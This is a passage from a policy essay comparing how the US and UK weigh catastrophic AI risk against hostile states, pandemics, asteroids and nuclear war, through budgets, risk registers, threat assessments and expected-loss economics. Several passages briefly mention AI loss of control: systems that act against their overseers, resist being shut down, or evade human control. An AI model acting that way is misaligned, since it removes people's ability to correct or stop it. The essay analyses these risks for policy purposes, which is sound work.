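# How governments weigh catastrophic AI risk against hostile states, pandemics and other disasters

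## The threats being compared and what it means to give one priority

Governments protect their populations against several kinds of danger at once. Hostile states may attack. Floods and epidemics return every few years or decades. Other disasters are so rare, or so new, that no living official has dealt with one. Money, staff and ministers' attention are limited, so devoting more to one danger usually leaves less for the others. Governments therefore end up ranking the dangers, whether or not they write the ranking down.

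Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition to the threats that governments weigh. Some researchers and officials think it could cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. Others think such a catastrophe is unlikely, too poorly understood to justify much spending, or less urgent than harm people are already suffering. Much of this disagreement is older than AI and concerns how a government should treat any severe danger that has rarely or never occurred.

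### Two lines in the American budget

Proposed US spending for 2027 is one way to compare the priority given to defending against a rival state's missiles and against an AI system that its makers can no longer control. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft defence bill, lists $35.6 billion for air and missile defence, including $32 billion for interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also wants $71.4 billion for nuclear weapons and the systems that deliver them, an arsenal whose main purpose is to deter a rival from attacking.

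The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads federal testing of commercial AI systems. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a plan to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The missile-defence figure is about 1,270 times the larger sum. The plan would fund testing AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers, studying Chinese models, tracking AI progress and promoting American AI abroad. It does not mention loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop them.

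The ratio needs careful interpretation because interceptors are expensive hardware, testing software is cheap, and other agencies also work on AI. Neither figure is law. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled, with stopgap money due to run out on 11 December 2026. Accounting for these points would narrow the gap but not come near to closing it.

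An obvious defence of the spending gap is that rival states own missiles, test them in view of satellites, and sometimes fire them, while a catastrophic loss of control of an AI system has never happened and may never happen. People disagree about how large a gap this justifies.

### Terms

US law defines two of the main terms used here. The figures in the last example below come from *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study of six dangers, carried out by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security.

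| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A danger from someone who intends harm | A rival state's missiles |
| Hazard | An accident or natural event | A river flood |
| Global catastrophic risk | The risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide | A pandemic that kills hundreds of millions |
| Existential risk | In US law, the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction | The impact of a very large asteroid |
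| Long-horizon threat | A threat whose worst effects will come, if at all, after the next budget or election | Sea-level rise late this century |
| Expected loss | The probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do | A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of ten |
| Deep uncertainty | A state in which experts cannot agree on probabilities, or on how actions lead to outcomes | Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to above 80% |

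The distinction between threats and hazards matters in practice because a government can deter an enemy or bargain with one, but can't do either with an asteroid. Ordinary speech blurs the distinction, as do American law and phrases such as "long-horizon threat". The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as examples of "global catastrophic and existential threats". AI can be either a threat or a hazard. A terrorist group that uses an AI model to design a pathogen is a threat, and a model that fails while running part of a power grid is a hazard. An AI system that pursues a goal nobody gave it fits neither word well, since no person intends the harm. The Code avoids this problem by using the phrase "intentional or accidental threats" for dangers from emerging technologies.

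Existential risk has a wider meaning outside the statute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work prompted much of the academic research, also counts outcomes that leave humanity alive but permanently unable to reach its potential. The term "global catastrophic risk" is even looser. One proposed threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so the threshold makes sense only for new events, not ongoing causes of death. The word "event" can also mislead, because Willis and colleagues include slow harms, such as those that might build up as operators hand more and more critical infrastructure to AI.

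Expected loss is the term with arithmetic in it. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about 300 metres across, big enough to devastate a country, arrives roughly every 100,000 years, and one about 3 kilometres across, big enough to devastate the planet, roughly every 10 million years. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the smaller would kill 10 million people and the larger all eight billion. Then:

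- smaller asteroid: 10 million deaths ÷ 100,000 years = 100 deaths a year
- larger asteroid: 8 billion deaths ÷ 10 million years = 800 deaths a year

The event that is a hundred times rarer carries eight times the expected loss. This calculation requires a frequency, which astronomers can supply in this case. Under deep uncertainty there is no agreed figure, and for nuclear war the expected loss varies as widely as the estimates of its likelihood.

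### Four kinds of evidence

Willis and colleagues compare six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They did not make probability the main basis of comparison because the dangers arise from such different processes that, in their view, a single set of probabilities would obscure more than it clarified. It helps to compare instead how we know about each danger, and to include hostile states on the same terms.

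Asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics and floods have left a record. Geologists can date old craters, and astronomers track the objects that might make new ones. Super-eruptions occur about once every 15,000 years. Over shorter periods, river gauges record floods and death registers record deaths from pandemics. The evidence is better for some kinds of pandemic than for others. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen.

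Nuclear winter is inferred from models in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, cools the planet and ruins harvests far from any battlefield. Physicists know what a nuclear explosion does from tests and two wartime uses, but nobody has observed what a thousand burning cities would do to the climate. Willis and colleagues rate such indirect effects as less predictable than the direct ones, though better studied than those of many other catastrophes. Estimates of late-century sea-level rise also depend on models, although tide gauges already show that the sea is rising. The estimates for 2100 rest on temperature projections that are robust for the near term but less certain for later decades.

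Intelligence services observe hostile states directly. They photograph missile silos, follow test launches and intercept messages, and they can often count what a rival has. But they have to judge what the rival will do, which depends on people who can change their minds within hours. Willis and colleagues note that the risk of nuclear war can shift quickly for this reason. Much of the evidence is also secret, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether the spending on a threat is justified.

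AI catastrophe includes misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, loss of control, and AI's worsening of other risks, such as nuclear war, pandemics and the failure of critical infrastructure. Writing in 2024, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about how likely or how bad any of this would be, and little rigorous modelling to fill the gap. Researchers have since learned a good deal about how AI systems misbehave, but AI catastrophe has no precedent, so planners still can't estimate its frequency from past cases. Researchers studying how AI might worsen a pandemic can draw on a century of epidemiology, but there is almost no comparable body of work on loss of control.

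### How AI joined an older list

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked on the US National Security Council, published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* in 2017. The book is about experts whose warnings officials failed to heed. Its second half covers seven possible future catastrophes: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, AI, the Internet of Things and genetic modification.

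Garber (2017), *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, reviewed a book by two National Security Council veterans for a US defence journal. Garber was surprised that the book offered no guide to choosing between these newer dangers and the threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, which were taking up most of senior officials' time. Garber called the newer dangers "perennial back-burner issues" and noted that federal agencies had experts on them, but that those experts were short of resources. Garber also doubted that officials weigh such threats on their merits, and argued that in practice the split depends on who has power and what incentives they have to act.

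Congress included emerging technologies in its list of catastrophic threats in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The best-known comparison came from people who build AI, in a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other risks to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and executives from Microsoft also signed, though a forum post about the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, noted that Meta was absent.

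The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. The brevity also made the statement vague. It contains no probability and no proposal, and "alongside" could mean equal funding or just a place on the agenda. It covers hostile states only in so far as they might start a nuclear war. The press release's headline put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which is a stronger claim than the one people signed. A finance ministry could not use the statement to set a budget, but it is still significant that leading scientists in the field, and the heads of companies selling the technology, would say this in public.

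### Three marks of priority

Anyone can call a threat a priority. A speech costs nothing to give and can name ten top priorities at once. Lists have the same weakness, because adding an entry takes nothing away from the entries already there. Staff, money and legal duties have to come from somewhere, so they reveal a choice, and outsiders can usually check them. Three marks are worth looking for:

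- **An office that answers for the threat.** Legislators know whom to question when the work goes badly.
- **A standing budget.** The money is part of regular yearly spending, so the burden falls on whoever wants to cut it.
- **A binding deadline or legal power.** The law sets a date by which officials must act, or lets them compel others to act.

A threat that officials acknowledge but that lacks one of these is a back-burner issue, to borrow Garber's phrase.

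Missile defence has had an office and a standing budget for years. The Missile Defense Agency requested $10.4 billion in fiscal 2025, and Military Times' *Missile Defense Agency's FY26 budget targets homeland missile defense* (2025) described its budget as relatively flat, which is typical of a standing budget.

Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's planned missile shield for the US homeland, shows that announcing a project does not secure regular funding for it, even when the president backs it and the threat is a traditional one. In 2025 the Pentagon put its entire $25 billion request for the project into a supplemental bill, outside the regular budget. By August 2026 the general in charge was warning that the project would not exist unless Congress made its funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). In November the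 Senate committee cut a $17 billion request for it. The committee thought that relying on reconciliation, a special budget procedure that does not recur every year, "threatens" the project's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). Its draft bill moves nearly $69 billion into regular appropriations, including $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, to make defence funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable".

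Some government offices are more firmly established than others. CAISI has staff but no statute of its own, so a later administration can more easily rename, redirect or close it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Deadlines also vary in what they require. The one in the 2022 Act requires a report on catastrophic risks every ten years, but not action to reduce them.

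The marks record effort, which may be misplaced. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so it may be sensible not to have a large budget for prevention. For AI, they listed ways to make a catastrophe less likely, from building safer systems to pausing development until safety protocols exist. They entered "not applicable" under response and recovery because how a catastrophe would unfold, and what would result, were too uncertain to say what a government would be recovering from.

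## How governments rank threats today

Governments also rank dangers in written assessments. In Britain, officials score each risk for likelihood and harm and plot the results on a grid. American intelligence agencies list threats in order but do not score them. Willis and colleagues at RAND declined to rank the six catastrophic risks they assessed by probability. The three approaches give different results for AI, more because of their methods than because of any judgement about how dangerous it is.

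### How the British register scores a risk

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for emergency planners and businesses. The current public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. The register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, ranging from heavy snow to an attack on a NATO ally, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

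Each risk has an owner, usually a department, which works through the same steps. The owner first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the risk that planners find plausible. For a pandemic, the scenario is an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population. The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious threats, which can change much faster. Finally, officials score the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment, and arrive at a single impact level from 1 to 5.

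| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each risk gets separate scores for likelihood and impact. The figures for deaths and cost are example indicators from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, which also lists more than 2,000 casualties as an indicator of level 5. These figures seem to hold for 2026 too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the new edition's "moderate" level as up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, the same as in 2025.

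Officials estimate likelihood in two ways. For hazards such as floods, they use records, models and expert analysis. Terrorists and hostile states do not attack at a steady rate, so for malicious threats officials judge whether someone intends to attack, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. They then turn those judgements into a percentage and plot it on the same axis as the likelihood of hazards.

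The two periods have an odd effect on that axis. Suppose a flood and a terrorist attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year. Then:

- flood, over five years: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%, which is band 4
- attack, over two years: 1 − 0.98² = 4.0%, which is band 3

Two equally likely events can land in different columns of a matrix that is supposed to allow "like-for-like comparison", because the British government assesses their likelihood over different periods. This difference is fairly new. In 2023 the government decided to lengthen the period for hazards from two years to five, a change that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed. Neither period is long enough to cover a danger expected in the late 2030s.

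Six risks in the 2026 register reach the top impact level, and only two of them, a pandemic and a failure of the water supply, also have a likelihood of 5 to 25%. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), written for people who plan for business disruption, identifies the same two as the most severe risks facing the country. However, it reports that only 3.4% of such planners named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern for the next five to ten years.

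British officials give a "nuclear miscalculation" that does not involve Britain or its allies a likelihood of 1 to 5% and an impact of only "significant", one level below a failure of the water supply. Such a war could kill millions of people abroad, but officials mainly score harm inside the UK, even when the event happens elsewhere, which probably explains the low impact rating. Under the same rule, they would score a worldwide disaster caused by AI mainly on the harm it did in Britain.

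### Where the impact scale stops

The top impact level, level 5, has no upper limit, so a far smaller event could get the same score as the pandemic scenario. In that scenario, half the UK population, about 34 million people, could fall ill. The register counts people who fall ill as casualties, so this would be some 17,000 times as many casualties as level 5 requires.

This can put risks in the wrong order. Take two invented events:

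- Event A has a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people. Its expected loss is 0.10 × 2,000 = 200 deaths.
- Event B has a 0.1% chance of killing 30 million people. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths.

Both events score 5 for impact when it is measured by deaths. Event A falls in likelihood band 4, in the same box as a pandemic. Event B's expected loss is 150 times as large as A's, but it falls in band 1, at the far left of the matrix, where a reader looking for priorities will probably look last.

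The cap on the deaths scale causes this misranking, not the use of a matrix as such. Each step up a scale multiplies the probability or the death toll by about five, so adding the two scores ranks risks roughly by expected loss, as long as neither scale is capped. If officials extended the deaths scale beyond level 5 in the same steps, 30 million deaths would be level 11. Event A would then total 4 + 5 = 9 and event B 1 + 11 = 12. The three-step gap corresponds to a factor of 125 in expected loss, close to the true ratio of 150. With the cap, B totals only 6 and ranks below A.

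Event B might not reach the matrix. Planners discard highly unlikely variations of a risk before scoring it, so they could replace the scenario that kills 30 million with one that kills far fewer.

This approach has a reasonable defence. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition presents the matrix as a way to compare risks and inform contingency planning. The registers are meant to cover a range of consequences planners should be ready for, whatever the cause, rather than every risk. For a local planner, an event that fills every hospital may call for much the same preparations whether it kills 20,000 people or 200,000. But the 2026 guide also says that standard scales let readers compare threats accurately and prioritise their actions, which a scale that stops at 1,000 deaths can't do for the worst events.

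### Why AI is not on the British matrix

AI does not appear on the matrix. The government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are single events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks do their damage gradually over years. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, the process by which germs become harder to treat. They last included chronic risks in the register in 2020.

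In July 2025 the UK government gave chronic risks their own publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 of them. The analysis argues that such risks are too systemic and long-lasting for the usual estimates of probability and impact to work well. Instead of scoring each risk, it summarises current evidence, discusses possible futures and includes a diagram of how the risk might worsen others.

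The entry on AI focuses on frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and tax revenue, and an AI arms race that would make international agreement harder. One line in the diagram says frontier AI might help someone design a biological weapon. The entry mentions that progress could outpace safety measures but does not discuss loss of control.

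"Chronic" is a sensible label for disinformation, bias and harm to jobs, which build up gradually, but it fits a sudden catastrophe badly. If an AI system disabled the power grid, or helped a terrorist group release a pathogen, the government would need an emergency response, and it defines acute risks as those that require one. In the 2025 register, it acknowledged that AI has implications "spanning chronic and acute risks".

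Climate change, a chronic risk, has no score of its own in the matrix, but heatwaves and coastal, river and surface-water flooding each have one. AI is covered in a similar but weaker way. Whenever officials update the register, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. The 2026 guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. This works for misuse, because the crime already has an entry and AI only changes its likelihood or severity. It works less well for loss of control. Some of the effects might resemble those of a cyberattack or of "digital resilience failure", a new entry that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. But those scenarios concern hackers and faulty technology, and planning for them would not necessarily prepare anyone for a system that resists being shut down.

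In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) neither promised this nor ruled it out, saying that officials keep the register under review so that it has the most suitable scenarios for emergency planning. The minister also disclosed that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register, which does include loss of control. When the new national register came out in July, the accompanying guide still gave AI as an example of a chronic risk.

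A separate register may well be the better place for technical detail, and the specialists who keep it probably understand AI better than a general emergency planner would. But it does not show how AI risks compare with others. Jarvis gave no likelihood, impact level or scenario, so an outsider cannot tell whether the department considers loss of control more or less serious than a pandemic or a national power cut. Anyone can look up how the risks on the main matrix compare and challenge those ratings.

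A second question, to the science department, was how ministries coordinate their preparations for loss of control of AI. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts take the possibility seriously, and described research on it. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studies the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and how prone models are to act against their developers' aims. A linked fund will distribute up to £27 million for work on keeping systems to their intended goals. Narayan did not name an official or committee that coordinates departments.

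That research is relevant to the official reason for leaving AI unscored. Officials already assess malicious threats without a reliable frequency, by judging intent, capability and vulnerability, and the institute is studying close equivalents of intent and capability. A government that can put a percentage on a chemical attack could, in principle, attempt one for loss of control, with a low confidence rating. The estimate might not be very useful, because experts disagree widely about the probability and RAND's researchers could not say what a government would be recovering from. Fire services and hospitals could not do much with an entry that has a guessed likelihood and no response plan. This seems to me a better argument for leaving loss of control off the matrix than the claim that AI is a gradual problem.

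### An American assessment built around adversaries

U.S. law requires intelligence agencies to report every year on threats to national security. The Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) focuses on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the next year. It has no likelihood bands or impact levels, so readers have to infer priority from the order of the chapters, the space each subject gets and the adjectives used to describe it.

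The chapter opens with threats to the US homeland: drug traffickers, other criminal groups and migration, then terrorism, foreign missiles and the Arctic. AI and quantum computing follow under "technological challenges". Next come armed conflict, space, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and finally the world's regions. The agencies explain only that they put homeland threats first and sorted the rest by type and geography, so AI's place ahead of weapons of mass destruction does not show that they consider it the greater threat. Their list of "top concerns" for the homeland is more informative. It includes organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction, but not AI.

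A one-year focus favours harm that is already happening. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025, and predicting more deaths next year doesn't require modelling an unprecedented event. But the agencies look further ahead when they have something to project, and they expect the number of missiles that threaten the homeland to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The introduction allows for this by including threats where attention now might prevent something worse later. So the time limit alone does not explain how the agencies treat AI. They can watch foreign missile programmes, count weapons and extend the trend, but they offer no comparable projection of what might go wrong with AI.

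Most of their short section on AI is about competition. They call China the most capable competitor in AI and report that it aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. They discuss how AI can be used to choose military targets, design weapons and sort intelligence, and why it is important to make advanced chips at home. In their account, the main danger is that a rival will gain an economic or military advantage.

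The agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". They add that military and intelligence applications need careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys them widely. But they give no scenario, no likelihood and no indication of how this worry compares with Chinese competition, which the assessment treats more specifically. The two concerns can also conflict, since officials told to keep ahead of China have a reason to deploy AI quickly even when keeping humans in control is a reason to wait. The assessment does not address what to do in that case.

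Neither climate change nor public health has a chapter. Extreme weather appears in the discussion of migration as something that drives people from poor countries, and biological weapons appear among the weapons of mass destruction. A natural pandemic has no section of its own, although it is one of the two most severe risks on the British matrix.

The American threat assessment comes from intelligence agencies, which exist largely to find out what foreign governments and armed groups are doing, whereas the British register draws on every department that might have to handle an emergency. The assessment's treatment of pandemics therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Washington considers them unimportant. But the assessment is an annual, public and prominent document, and an official who took it for a complete list of dangers would get a skewed picture. Like a natural pandemic, loss of control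 over AI is at a disadvantage in the assessment because it could happen without an enemy and could begin in an American laboratory.

### RAND's comparison without a ranking

Congress asked for a broader assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which also covers dangers not caused by an enemy. In the assessment that followed, Willis and colleagues gave AI the same kind of analysis as nuclear war.

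Converting their findings to the British likelihood scale shows why they declined to rank the six dangers by probability. The conversion below covers events anywhere in the world and assumes that the risk is the same every year. For nuclear war, it spreads the risk over the roughly 75 years left in this century.

| Danger | What Willis and colleagues found on likelihood | Evidence | Chance in five years | UK likelihood band |
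|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-eruption | About once in 15,000 years | Geological record | 0.03% | 1 |
| Asteroid, 300 metres | About once in 100,000 years | Craters and telescopes | 0.005% | 1 |
| Asteroid, 3 kilometres | About once in 10 million years | Craters and telescopes | 0.00005% | 1 |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to above 80% this century | Disputed, and dependent on leaders' decisions | Near zero to about 10% | Anywhere from 1 to 4 |
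| Natural pandemic | Becoming more common | Strong | 5–25%, by the UK register's own estimate | 4 |
| Climate change | A process already under way | Robust for the near term, weaker for later decades | Does not apply | None (chronic) |
| AI catastrophe | No well-founded estimate | Little, as of 2024 | Unknown | None (chronic) |

The first three rows have reasonably good estimates behind them, but the British scale loses most of that information. The super-eruption is more than 600 times as likely as the larger asteroid, yet both fall in the bottom band. Estimates for nuclear war differ so much that they span four of the five bands, and a dot in the middle would suggest an agreement that does not exist. The British matrix draws lines out from each dot to show uncertainty, but the line for nuclear war would cover most of the scale.

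Willis and colleagues did not have to estimate a probability, so they could describe the AI risk, say how poor the evidence was and list possible measures against it. The British matrix has no place for a danger without a likelihood. A government that uses such a matrix can drop a risk from discussion simply because nobody could score it.

RAND's approach also has a drawback. A finance ministry official with another $100 million to spend could learn from the assessment which dangers have good evidence and which have practical remedies, but not where the money should go first. Willis and colleagues don't say how to weigh a well-measured but extremely rare danger against a poorly understood one that may be much more likely. The official would have to judge that with less help than the British register gives on floods.

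Another weakness is that the 2022 Act requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is often enough for supervolcanoes but not for AI. If the Department of Homeland Security keeps to that minimum, it will not officially compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics again until about 2034. American intelligence agencies revise their assessment every year, and British officials can now update risks whenever the evidence changes.

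## The case for spending in proportion to expected loss

Several economists, lawyers and philosophers think governments should make the calculation that RAND's researchers declined to make. They want officials to estimate the expected loss from each catastrophe, then keep spending on protection as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of that loss. Calling this spending "in proportion to expected loss" is slightly misleading, because the rule depends on how much loss the spending can prevent. It justifies no spending to prevent a supervolcanic eruption that nobody can stop, however large the expected loss, but it may justify spending a great deal on a smaller danger with a cheap remedy.

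The argument has four premises:

- Harm should count in proportion to its probability.
- The worst cases make up most of the expected loss.
- Affordable measures would make those cases less likely.
- Governments spend far less on such measures than their ordinary cost-benefit rules would justify.

For AI, the premise about affordable measures matters most and has the least evidence behind it.

### Pricing a small chance of death

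American agencies already put a dollar value on the risk of death when they write rules on road safety or pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, which values small reductions in many people's risk, not the life of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with a base year of 2025. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies infer such figures mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

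Now take a programme that cuts every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points:

- expected lives saved: 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000
- value: 340,000 × $14.2 million = $4.83 trillion

That is about a sixth of what the US economy produces in a year. The table shows how much the answer changes with the assumptions. The last two columns assume the benefit arrives ten years from now and discount it at 3% and 7% a year, the two rates that federal guidance prescribes.

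| Each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe | Share of that risk the programme removes | Expected lives saved | Value with no discounting | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 340,000 | $4.83 trillion | $3.59 trillion | $2.45 trillion |
| 1% | 1% | 34,000 | $483 billion | $359 billion | $245 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3,400 | $48 billion | $36 billion | $25 billion |
| 0.01% | 1% | 340 | $4.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.5 billion |

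Over ten years, the choice of discount rate changes the value by at most a factor of two. The probability and the programme's effectiveness change it by a factor of a thousand between the top and bottom rows, and nobody can measure either of them for AI.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, suggested a way to assess spending without first estimating the probability of a disaster. His "inverse cost-benefit analysis" divides what a government spends on preventing the disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is roughly the probability of disaster at which the spending would be justified. At $14.2 million each, the lives of all 340 million Americans are worth $4.83 quadrillion. The $28 million proposed for CAISI, the federal unit that tests AI systems, would then be justified by a yearly chance of about 1 in 170 million of losing all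 those lives. Saving two statistical lives a year would also justify that budget.

This result doesn't prove that officials think the risk is that low. They may doubt that a bigger budget would improve safety, and other agencies and the AI companies also spend money on the problem. The test also doesn't count against missile defence, because the $35.6 billion in the Senate's draft bill would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a strike killing ten million Americans by 1 in 4,000.

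### Why the worst cases dominate the sum

When the death toll from a type of disaster grows faster than its likelihood shrinks, the rarer events carry the larger expected loss, as with the two asteroids. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people happens every ten years, and each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event only five times rarer. The expected loss is then 100 deaths a year from disasters of that size, 200 from those ten times larger, and 400 from the next size up. If each step made events twenty times rarer instead, the expected loss would halve each time, and the smallest disasters would carry the largest share. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail.

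Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, took this reasoning to its limit in a 2009 paper on climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns a society with too little data to know how likely ruin is. Suppose that halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them, a common assumption about risk aversion, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each halving then doubles the expected value of a dollar set aside for that outcome (4 × ½ = 2), and the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ... has no limit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to have a little more wealth in the worst future. Weitzman didn't recommend this. He concluded that the answer depends heavily on how an analyst treats the most extreme outcomes, about which there is hardly any data.

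William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for work on climate, replied that the infinity comes from two special assumptions: that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, and that the probability of ruin falls slowly enough. By the same reasoning, society should spend without limit against a minute chance of an asteroid impact, which no society does. Nordhaus added that people can learn and change course, so governments can cut emissions harder if the climate warms faster than expected.

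Nordhaus's first point is fairly easy to accommodate, because using the value of a statistical life caps the loss and so keeps the sum finite. His point about learning is harder to settle for AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) argue that there would be no room for trial and error, because a misaligned system that had taken control would prevent anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it. Someone who expects smaller, recoverable failures to come first has more reason to side with Nordhaus.

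### A programme that passes the test

Shulman and Thornley offer the most fully costed version of the argument, counting only the interests of people living now. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and consider three causes. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the probabilities over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is then 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Five billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of humanity, so an American's chance of dying this way in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

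They then price a set of measures for the decade at $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion, and assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This is a different quantity from the 0.1-point cut in everyone's chance of death used above, because some people would survive the catastrophe. Their calculation makes cautious choices at nearly every step:

- expected American lives saved: 330 million × 5/9 × 0.001, or about 181,500
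- value at $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Transportation Department's range at the time: $1.27 trillion
- value if the benefit comes only after ten years, discounted at 7%: $646 billion

The benefits of the measures are more than 1.5 times the costs. If the effect is 0.5 points, which the two consider more realistic, and the calculation uses a value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

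Critics could object that the inputs are invented. Shulman and Thornley concede that their figures for AI are the most speculative, but reply that the figures need not be accurate as long as the true risk exceeds some low value. This reply is fair for most of the package, because about 94% of the money goes to biological threats, and the United States has a record of pandemics to work from. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the country at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures cost less than that, and would be justified even if nobody ever engineered a pathogen.

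AI spending has no such fallback. It accounts for only $10 billion of the package, so the package could pass as a whole even if the AI spending would not pass alone. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. If the risk from AI this decade is 1%, that means removing about 0.15% of the risk, which seems a modest requirement, but if the risk is 0.01%, it means removing about 15%, which nobody could promise.

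### What a dollar of safety buys

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares AI risk with Covid-19. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to deal with a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 per person is roughly 6% of GDP a year.

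That figure assumes that money could remove the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones builds a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which humanity either dies out or carries on. The person should keep paying for safety until another dollar of it is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. This gives:

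s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

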